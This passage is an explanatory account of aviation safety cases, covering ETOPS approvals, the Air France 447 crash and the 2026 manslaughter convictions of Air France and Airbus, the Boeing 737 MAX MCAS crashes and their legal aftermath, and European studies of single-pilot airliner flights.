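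When the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines entered service, the FAA granted 180 minutes to both the aircraft and United (Aviation Week, *FAA Grants Full ETOPS To Boeing 777, United; JAA Plans 120-Minute Limit*). The Joint Aviation Authorities, a body of European regulators, would not go beyond 120 minutes at entry. For the version with General Electric engines, they wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before allowing 180. European operators were held to the shorter limit for a year, according to Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*.

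Neither side could establish the required shutdown rate by counting shutdowns. Even if all 1,000 test cycles had been eight-hour flights, 16,000 engine-hours without a shutdown would have shown only that the rate was below 0.19 per 1,000, about nine times the limit. Europe's 50,000 hours, if also free of shutdowns, would have shown that it was below 0.06, three times the limit. But the extra hours could expose a serious flaw that the tests had missed, or a problem that appeared only when ordinary airline mechanics maintained the engines. The American approach relied more heavily on Boeing having anticipated the important faults, while Europe withheld some of the permission in case it had not.

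The later record largely supports the FAA's decision. DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger that ETOPS was meant to address, which excludes crashes with other causes, such as Air France 447. But in January 2013 regulators grounded the Boeing 787, another twin designed for these routes from the start, after two serious failures of its lithium-ion batteries. DeSantis argues that such new technology needs the same scrutiny as engines. Studying the faults of earlier aircraft helps less when a component has no close predecessor.

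Airlines can still choose between experience and tested procedures to qualify for 180 minutes. A chart in Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) shows that an operator of twins can build up gradually, with about a year of flying before each increase, or qualify when the aircraft enters service by submitting a plan and validating its processes. It can apply for 207 or 240 minutes at any time after that. Beyond 240 minutes, the airline needs 24 months of operating experience, at least 12 of them at 240 minutes, and the chart shows no alternative based on testing.

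## Air France 447: the pilots, the airline and the manufacturer

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The autopilot had disconnected when ice disrupted the plane's speed readings for about a minute. Two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they lost control of the plane even though its engines were working normally. In May 2026 a French appeal court convicted both the airline and the manufacturer of involuntary manslaughter.

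### Three sensors with the same weakness

An airliner's computer calculates its speed by comparing the pressure of the oncoming air, measured by a forward-facing tube called a Pitot probe, with the pressure of the surrounding air, measured by other sensors. The A330 has three Pitot probes feeding three independent systems. If one system's speed differs too much from the other two, the flight computers discard it.

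That arrangement can handle one faulty probe. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably obstructed more than one probe. Crystals bounce off the outside of a probe but can collect inside the tube faster than its heater can clear them. The measured pressure and the indicated speed then fall, usually for a minute or two. The three probes were passing through the same cloud, so having three gave little protection. The case for extended twin-engine flights is weaker for the same reason, because a single cause can make both engines fail.

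The certification standard required probes to withstand supercooled water, droplets that stay liquid below freezing, at altitudes up to 30,000 feet. Flight 447 met ice crystals at 35,000 feet. Airbus said its probes far exceeded the standard, but in April 2009 it told Air France that even the newer probe's developers had not considered ice crystals. The aircraft was therefore approved to fly in conditions in which no one had been required to show that the probes worked.

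### Four minutes and twenty-three seconds

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time. The copilot at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The copilot beside him had 6,547 flying hours.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. Once the speeds disagreed, the computers also switched the flight controls from "normal law", the A330's usual mode, to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers limit the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, but normal law prevents this even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law replaces that protection with a stall warning. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is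 only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off the warning, and the cockpit does not display the angle.

The pilot flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, while moving the stick almost from stop to stop to control the roll. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds. He then noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and slowing. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled back again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. By then all the displayed speeds were consistent again.

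The captain returned at about 2:11:42, and within seconds the stall warning stopped, after sounding for 54 seconds. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The warning stopped because the system treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and disables the warning, mainly to prevent false alarms. About half a minute later, the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was the right response to a stall. The speeds became valid again, and the warning, which had been silent when the stall was deepest, came back as the crew began to correct it.

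The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28 with its nose 16 degrees up.

A pilot who takes over from a fail-passive automatic landing has one rehearsed action to perform, a go-around. These copilots had to work out what had failed, at night and in turbulence, while messages accumulated on their screens. If the pilot flying had held the nose near its cruising angle of 2.5 degrees and left the thrust alone, the aircraft would probably have stayed close to level until the airspeed readings returned. But blocked probes also make the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, which could lead a pilot to pull back on the stick, as could a fear of flying too fast. BEA notes that pilots were taught in theory lessons that the high-speed stall was as dangerous as the low-speed one, although modern wings have made it much less dangerous.

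The first cause on BEA's list is the disagreement between the measured speeds. The other five concern the crew, from "inappropriate control inputs" to their failure to diagnose the stall. BEA investigates to improve safety and says it does not apportion blame, but someone who read only that list could still conclude that the pilots crashed a flyable aircraft.

### What the crew had practised

Each of the three pilots had done one simulator exercise in flying an A330 with unreliable speed readings. It simulated a failure just after take-off, with the aircraft staying in normal law and no alarm sounding. Air France and Airbus defended this choice, arguing that crews cannot practise every phase of flight and that the failure is most critical near the ground. That is a fair argument for choosing that phase, but the exercise left the crew without practice at the combination they met, a high-altitude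 failure with reduced protection and a stall warning.

The stall exercises that BEA traced for the two copilots were part of their earlier training on the smaller A320, in 1998 and 2004. The regulations did not require special teamwork training for two copilots left to fly without their captain. In 2006, three years before the accident, an internal Air France commission reported that the handling skills of long-haul pilots were sometimes weak, so the airline already had evidence of the fading skills that Bainbridge described.

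### Why "major" kept the aircraft flying

Regulators rank failures by the harm they could cause and require the worse ones to be rarer. Airbus ranked a sudden loss of speed readings as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and this affected who would decide what to do next.

Under its arrangement with the European regulator, EASA, Airbus reviewed incident reports every week. If an incident might reveal an "unsafe condition", Airbus had to take it to EASA, which could issue an airworthiness directive, an order that operators must obey. In other cases, Airbus could usually analyse the incident, send airlines advice or modifications, and close the case itself. Under EASA's guidance, an unsafe condition could include a workload so heavy that the crew "cannot be relied upon" to perform their tasks accurately.

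*Les fautes retenues*, a summary by the Paris appeal court, treats this ranking as a separate fault. The court found that Airbus, by keeping the failure at "major", deprived EASA of the chance to order changes in procedures and training. The ranking also prevented the grounding of the aircraft, which a "hazardous" ranking would have made possible.

According to the BEA, the failure was ranked "major" on the basis of experience in service and the assumption that crews were trained in the procedure. The designer was therefore relying on airlines to prepare their pilots, as Boeing relied on pilots' reactions when it classified a hazard on the 737 MAX. Air France did train its pilots, but for a different version of the problem. Because the failure was ranked only "major", no regulator ordered anyone to check whether the training matched the failure.

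Air France identified fifteen similar incidents that happened before the accident, including those it found only afterwards, and the crew kept control in every one. Airbus could cite this record, but fifteen cases are weak evidence that pilots could be trusted to cope. By the rule of three, they show only that fewer than about one crew in five would fail. Incidents at other airlines would tighten that estimate. The fifteen incidents were also not all mild. In at least one, the angle of attack reached 13 degrees, about twice the angle at which flight 447's continuous warning began.

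### Where incident reporting broke down

Airlines learn about rare dangers mostly from flights that end safely. A crew reports a problem to the airline, the airline tells the manufacturer, and the manufacturer tells the regulator if the problem could make the aircraft unsafe. Every crew that might face the same problem should then receive a warning or a repaired aircraft.

Air France collected this information from crews and from flight recordings. Crews had to file air safety reports after certain events and could also send voluntary and anonymous reports. Analysts searched the recordings for values outside set limits. A 1974 agreement with staff organisations restricted when analysts could identify a crew and barred managers from using the data from these recordings to monitor individuals. Such confidentiality encourages pilots to admit mistakes they might otherwise hide.

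Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews filed nine safety reports of unreliable speeds in cruise. Seven mentioned the stall warning, and two captains wrote that the failure could be destabilising because the crew had to make sense of several problems at once. After the accident, the airline searched its recordings and found six more cases. The crews had not filed safety reports for these, only maintenance notes that described the symptoms partially or not at all.

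Air France discussed the nine reports at weekly safety meetings and gave most of the follow-up to its maintenance division, which began telling Airbus about the incidents in July 2008. In the autumn Airbus replied that ice crystals were probably the cause, that a newer probe was unlikely to help and that no solution would remove the risk completely. In November Air France suggested probes from another manufacturer, Goodrich. On 15 April 2009 Airbus reported that the newer probe now appeared to perform much better and offered Air France a trial. The airline decided instead to replace the probes on all its A330s and A340s. On 19 May, with the new probes on order, Air France closed the case at its safety meeting. The first batch arrived on 26 May, six days before the crash, but mechanics had not yet fitted new probes to the aircraft that flew as flight 447.

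The risk to crews received less attention than the probes. Safety staff interviewed most of the pilots who had filed reports and heard nothing that suggested immediate danger. But every pilot they could interview had coped, so the interviews could not show how a less prepared crew would react. In November 2008 the airline sent pilots a note describing six incidents. The note stated that the crews had felt no approach to a stall "despite the activation of the stall warning", and it did not repeat the procedure for unreliable speeds. A pilot could have concluded that a stall warning in these circumstances was probably false, but nobody knows whether the crew of flight 447 did.

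After several incidents between 1999 and 2001, the French regulator asked Airbus to introduce a new emergency procedure and replace some earlier probes. In a report on WTOP, the Associated Press found that Airbus had known since at least 2002 of problems with the type of probe on the crashed aircraft.

### Two courts and the question of cause

Investigating judges dismissed the case on 29 August 2019, according to a chronology by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). A chamber of the appeal court overruled them on 12 May 2021 and sent both companies to trial. The trial court acquitted the companies on 17 April 2023, as the prosecutors had recommended. The prosecution service nevertheless appealed ten days later, and at the second trial, in autumn 2025, it asked for convictions. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court found both companies guilty and fined each company the maximum of €225,000, which is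 less than €1,000 for each person who died.

The trial court had accepted in 2023 that the companies were careless and civilly liable. It acquitted them because nobody had shown with certainty that their carelessness caused the crash, as Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) recounts. On this view, the pilots' actions made the prosecution's case difficult, because other crews had survived the same failure and better information might not have changed what this crew did.

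The appeal court considered the accident as a process that had begun long before the probes froze. The companies' faults had accumulated over time and produced the situation in which the pilots acted, so the pilots' actions were one link in the chain and did not break it. The court described each fault as an "indirect, but certain" contribution to the deaths. It found four faults by Airbus:

- Airbus had not provided a cockpit message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds, which it should have done after the first incidents involving all three probes.
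- It had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure before the accident.
- It had underestimated the seriousness of the failure by keeping it at "major".
- It had been slow to warn airlines, and its delays held back decisions about training.

Against Air France it found two:

- The airline's training was missing or unsuitable for the situation that the crew faced.
- It made too little use of its own crews' reports, and so gave pilots neither the information they needed nor an effective response to the recurring incidents.

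Some of these findings support the court's view of causation better than others. The copilots knew within eleven seconds that they had lost their speed readings, so a message about the cause would have helped mainly by directing them to the right procedure. Training in stall recovery probably mattered more. The court's experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its altitude when the captain returned, but someone would have had to recognise the stall after the warning had stopped. A grounding would certainly have prevented this flight, but a "hazardous" ranking would only have allowed EASA to order one, and EASA might have chosen a milder measure. The court is most persuasive when it considers the faults together, because a directive, suitable training and a prompt warning would have given the crew several more chances to avoid the stall or escape it.

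The court called Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible". It did not rule out errors by the pilots, but it found that nobody had prepared them for what it called an "extremely complex failure". According to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the pilots had gone "as far as their abilities allowed" and that "nothing can be held against them".

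Elish had used flight 447 as an example of the moral crumple zone, and the judgment nearly reverses that pattern. The French pilots' union SNPL, a party to the case with an interest in its outcome, welcomed the judgment in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) as proof that the accident was more than an isolated human error. That view is consistent with BEA's report. The court's word "solely" is harder to reconcile with the report, since BEA lists the pilot's control inputs among the causes. The two are compatible if the court was referring to blame, because a person can help cause a disaster without being culpable for it.

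Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight*, its statement of 21 May 2026, that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the public prosecutor's submissions. The last point holds only for the first trial. At the appeal, the fines were in line with the prosecution's request, according to Boursorama's *Airbus se pourvoit en cassation après sa condamnation*. Air France said it regretted the conviction and pointed out that earlier decisions had dismissed its criminal liability. Both companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court, where Airbus wants a review of the legal questions. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the convictions are not final.

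In September 2026 a Paris criminal court used similar reasoning to convict the Spanish airline Swiftair over a 2014 crash in Mali that killed 116 people, as Boursorama's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports. Ice had again blocked pressure sensors, this time after the anti-icing system had been left off, and the crew did not respond correctly before the aircraft stalled. The court found that negligence in the crew's training had certainly contributed to the accident, and imposed the same maximum fine. A Spanish court had dismissed the case against Swiftair in 2016.

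### New probes and practice at stalling

In August 2009, EASA ordered airlines to remove the type of airspeed probe fitted to flight 447 from all A330s and A340s, and to fit Goodrich probes in at least two of the three positions. Mixing manufacturers makes it less likely that the same ice will make every probe fail at once. The United States did not add ice crystals to its icing requirements for new designs until 2014, and Europe followed in 2015.

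Both the amount and the content of stall training changed. Pilots had mostly practised the approach to a stall, and instructors often expected them to add power and lose as little height as possible. In 2010 Airbus introduced a procedure in which pilots first lower the nose to reduce the angle of attack, even though the aircraft loses height, and adjust thrust later. BEA's 41 recommendations covered pilot training, simulators, cockpit design and the handling of incident reports, among other subjects.

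In 2013 the FAA gave US airlines until March 2019 to train pilots to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable speed readings. Much of the impetus came from another 2009 accident, in which a regional airliner stalled near Buffalo, New York. Since December 2019, European rules have required new airline pilots to practise recovering from unusual attitudes during at least three hours of flying in a real aeroplane. Many simulators could not reproduce an airliner's behaviour after it stalled, so in 2016 the FAA set standards for this to keep crews from learning the wrong response.

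## Boeing 737 MAX: a design that relied on pilots to react in seconds

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. On both flights a false reading from one sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. When Boeing assessed the danger of such a failure, it had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds.

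### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG. At a high angle of attack, the new engines and their housings tend to lift the nose. US rules do not allow the pilot's controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like the NG that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

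MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser nose-down, up to a set limit. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches, but using them reset MCAS, which activated again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later. The limit applied to each activation separately, so a sensor stuck at a high reading could keep the cycle going. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted nose-down electric trim, but Boeing had to disable that protection while MCAS was operating.

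The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side.

At first Boeing limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Flight tests showed that more movement was necessary at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could push it to full nose-down. It moved 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so a full activation lasted a little over nine seconds.

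### The Lion Air flights

The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months old when the captain's speed and altitude readings began to fail intermittently. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had calibrated it wrongly. The installation test should have exposed the error, but the engineer recorded no values and later gave investigators photographs of a different aircraft.

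That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. The captain compared the instruments, decided his own were wrong and handed control to the first officer. A third pilot, in the spare cockpit seat, warned them the aircraft was diving. After twelve MCAS activations, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

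The same fault occurred on the next morning's flight. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the displays showed that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings differed. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. They soon extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain trimmed the nose back up each time, while the first officer looked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and began to read it.

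The captain then asked the first officer to take over, but didn't mention how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer mostly pressed the trim switch for only a second or two at a time, while MCAS ran for as long as eight seconds. By the end, holding the nose up required a pull of more than 100 pounds (45 kg), above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the captain's request.

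### The Ethiopian Airlines flight

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019 by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the second crash using preliminary data. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker started, and the speed and altitude readings diverged. After the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of that movement. Five seconds later MCAS activated again. He fully reversed this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim.

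The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the FAA had told MAX pilots to do after the Lion Air crash. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser holding the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary report, the crew found that manual trim was not working. The data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact. A pilot made two brief nose-up inputs, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time.

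### Why Boeing rated the failure "major"

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the same rating Airbus gave to the loss of speed readings on the A330. A major failure may add to the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. The limit for such failures is about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in 10 million for "hazardous" failures. Because of the lower rating, Boeing did not have to use a second sensor or trace every combination of faults that could trigger MCAS.

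The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, trim at once to relieve the force on the column, and follow memorised procedures if necessary. KNKT found that Boeing, following FAA guidance, also expected pilots to respond within three seconds. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models and the FAA accepted them, so the weakness was in the certification method as well as in Boeing's judgement.

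Boeing tested this assumption only in part. In a simulator, its staff moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. They did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the pilots faced no stick shaker or disagreement warnings. Investigators differ on whether the tests covered the enlarged system. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in the simulator after the change and kept the rating, while KNKT found that the tests never moved the stabiliser more than 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to trim out each movement completely.

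The flight data support only half of Boeing's assumption. Both Lion Air captains felt the force of the first activation and pulled on the column within about three seconds. But on the fatal flight, the captain did not use the trim switches until ten seconds into the first activation and eight seconds into the second. The crew on the previous evening took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to identify the problem.

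The pilots had been trained to expect a typical trim runaway, in which the stabiliser keeps moving. MCAS instead moved it, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and waited five seconds before moving it again. The noise of the stick shaker may also have masked the sound of the trim wheel turning.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. In seven recommendations to the FAA, it called for Boeing and the makers of other US-certified airliners to reassess every case in which they had counted on pilots to act immediately and correctly, this time including all the alerts that the fault could produce. It also called for the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules, and require displays that direct crews to the most urgent action.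 The NTSB compared the 737 MAX crews' difficulties with those of the Air France 447 pilots.

The older 737s show how much depended on the rating. KNKT cites 25 stick-shaker activations in 17 years, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, over more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. A single sensor with that record is a hundred times more reliable than a "major" rating requires, borderline for "hazardous", and a hundred times too unreliable for the one-in-a-billion standard that applies when a failure could destroy the aircraft. Boeing could justify a single sensor only because it counted on the pilots as the second safeguard.

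### Missing from the manual

Boeing nevertheless told those pilots nothing about MCAS. In March 2016, the same month it decided to expand the system, it proposed to the FAA that MCAS be left out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences from the NG. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered any failure. It could also cite a rule against filling flight manuals with information that is not directly related to airworthiness or not under the crew's control. The FAA accepted the proposal, though the minutes of its meetings with Boeing do not formally record why. The FAA's final report on MAX pilot training, published in July 2017, did not mention MCAS.

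KNKT believes that knowing about MCAS would have improved the accident crew's chances. In their discussions, Boeing and the FAA did not consider a false sensor reading that triggered the system repeatedly. There is still a reasonable case for keeping manuals short, and the crew on the evening before the crash saved their aircraft without having heard of MCAS.

Every MAX should also have warned its crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered the error soon after the aircraft entered service, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a fix for the next software update. With the warning, the crew on 28 October would probably have reported a sensor disagreement, and the engineers in Jakarta would then have had instructions for finding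 the faulty part.

### Certification work done by Boeing

Since 2009 the FAA had let Boeing choose employees to carry out certain certification tasks on the FAA's behalf, under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. These employees could find that a design met the standards, while an FAA office supervised the programme. The FAA still issued the aircraft's certificate, whereas US carmakers certify their own vehicles. But according to the Indonesian findings reported by the Anchorage Daily News (2019), the FAA had delegated the safety assessment of MCAS entirely to Boeing.

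The FAA could therefore miss a change that Boeing had not documented properly. After raising the limit to 2.5 degrees, Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff and updated one description of the system. It did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. KNKT faulted Boeing for the missing documents and the FAA for insufficient oversight.

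Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, argues that this made matters worse, because two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months meant that the regulatory system was flawed. It also accuses the FAA of regulatory capture, or serving the industry it is supposed to oversee.

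### The part played by the airlines

KNKT listed nine contributing factors to the crash. According to Molloy (2019) in *Lion Air Flight 610*, it concluded that Boeing set off a chain of events that would not have ended in disaster without other failures.

The crew who landed safely on 28 October reported the speed and altitude warnings to the engineers, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. The engineers therefore worked on the wrong problem. The next crew did not discuss the aircraft's recent faults before departure. The first officer took more than three minutes to find a checklist whose first steps he should have known by heart. His training records already noted difficulty with aircraft handling. Neither pilot declared an emergency, so air traffic control kept interrupting them with new headings.

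Lion Air's maintenance and safety reporting were also weak. The airline counted a fault as repetitive when it occurred twice in 30 days, but its maintenance contractor waited for three occurrences. Hazard reports made up only about 5% of the airline's safety reports in December 2018. Better maintenance would probably have grounded the aircraft that crashed, but it would not have fixed MCAS on any other MAX.

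The Ethiopian crash caused a sharper dispute. In its December 2022 final report, Ethiopia's accident bureau blamed MCAS for making the aircraft unrecoverable. The NTSB objected that the crew's actions, their management of engine thrust and the airline's training had also contributed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. When the bureau left these comments out of its report, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

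Both sides had a national interest, since the Ethiopian state owns the airline and Boeing is American. A statement from the French investigators gives the NTSB's criticism some support. BEA (2023) agreed with Ethiopia about the role of MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance, especially after the sensor's vane broke and before MCAS first activated. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some participants in the investigation went further and concluded that the pilots' performance played a greater part than the design.

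The criticism of the crews is partly fair, because a crew that had reduced thrust and trimmed fully before using the cutout switches would have had a better chance. But if ordinary pilots had to perform that well to survive the failure of one sensor, then "major" was the wrong rating. The NTSB wrote in 2019 that experts generally agree that aircraft design should limit the consequences of human error.

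### Grounding and return to service

The FAA first responded by relying on pilots again, and the aircraft kept flying. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to add details to the runaway-trim procedure, including an instruction to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

The accident record already justified a stronger measure. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash. If MCAS had met the standard for catastrophic failures of one in a billion per flight hour, the chance of even one such crash in that time would have been about 1 in 2,000. Regulators could hope that better-informed pilots would prevent another crash, but they had no evidence of how pilots would perform with all the alarms sounding.

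China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, while China's grounding lasted until January 2023. Boeing says the redesigned MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the control column. The FAA also required a working disagreement warning on every MAX, changes to the stabiliser trim wiring, new emergency procedures and simulator training for pilots.

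The software changes moved responsibility towards Boeing, because its system must now detect a bad sensor and limit its own effect before any pilot reacts. Training gives pilots knowledge they should have had from the start, but it also moves some responsibility towards them and their airlines, who have less excuse if pilots respond badly.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate safety-critical controls without a pilot's command, and they face penalties for concealing it. The FAA must approve each employee who does certification work on its behalf. Before it delegates the review of a critical design feature, it must also check the designer's assumptions about human behaviour. That last requirement most directly addresses the error in the MCAS assessment, but its value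 depends on whether the FAA tests those assumptions under realistic conditions.

### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. Unlike the French case over flight 447, the charge did not cover the deaths themselves. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years and then drop it if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion and complied with anti-fraud laws.

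Prosecutors took only one individual to trial: Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, whom they accused of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the system's expansion. A jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict shows how hard it is to hold one employee responsible for a decision made across a large organisation, but it does not show that Boeing was innocent.

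The families of the dead then won a ruling that their relatives were legally victims of Boeing's alleged crime. They argued that an honest account of MCAS would have led the FAA to require training that would have prevented both crashes, as their lawyer Paul Cassell sets out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor also found that prosecutors had violated the families' rights by not consulting them about the 2021 agreement, but later ruled that he could offer no remedy.

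On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel covering an unused door came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached its obligations. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea and offered a non-prosecution agreement instead. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists its terms:

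- a fine of $243.6 million
- $444.5 million more for the victims' families
- $455 million for Boeing's compliance, safety and quality programmes.

Prosecutors argued that a trial might end in acquittal and leave Boeing with no further punishment. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed the law gave him no power to refuse, though he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". On 31 March 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously refused to revive the case. Yamat reports in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* that 31 families had asked the court to reopen it, while Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 others supported the agreement.

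Boeing has therefore paid large sums without a criminal conviction over the crashes. In the civil litigation, it accepted liability in November 2021 for compensatory damages over the Ethiopian crash, so juries had to decide only how much each family should receive. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reports that the family of a former United Nations executive was preparing to ask a third federal jury in Illinois to decide its damages.

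## Flying airliners with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed flying large airliners with fewer pilots in the cockpit. Europe's regulator postponed a decision on the idea before any airline had tried it with passengers. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. Under *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would fly the whole trip.

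*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) recounts that an airliner's cockpit in the 1950s held a pilot, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios, navigation equipment and engine monitoring gradually took over the specialized work of the last three. The copilot is harder to replace, because much of the job is checking what the pilot does.

Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to review whether single-pilot airline flights were feasible, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on a plan to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long flight by 2025. Lufthansa ran trials but had no plans to adopt the practice. EASA required any smaller crew to be at least as safe as two pilots are now, and commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre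 on whether this was possible.

### What a sleeping copilot cannot do

European guidance lets a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during cruise, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The new proposal would extend that absence to up to 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined more than twenty situations that could arise in that time.

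The researchers' first concern was that the lone pilot might fall ill or asleep. In an older simulator experiment, pilots took 90 seconds on average, and at most four minutes, to notice that a colleague was feigning subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no instrument that could do this as well. A copilot notices sweating, closing eyes or an illogical action, and can ask the pilot a question. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they would often notice a problem later than a copilot would, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

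Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a crew of two. *Sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeper would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, and some medical conditions shorten that interval.

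A lone pilot would also have nobody there to catch mistakes. Software can check predictable tasks, such as following each step of a procedure, but the researchers found no technology that could check every decision.

### Eighteen simulated emergencies

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. Each crew flew two scenarios in which the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone until something went wrong.

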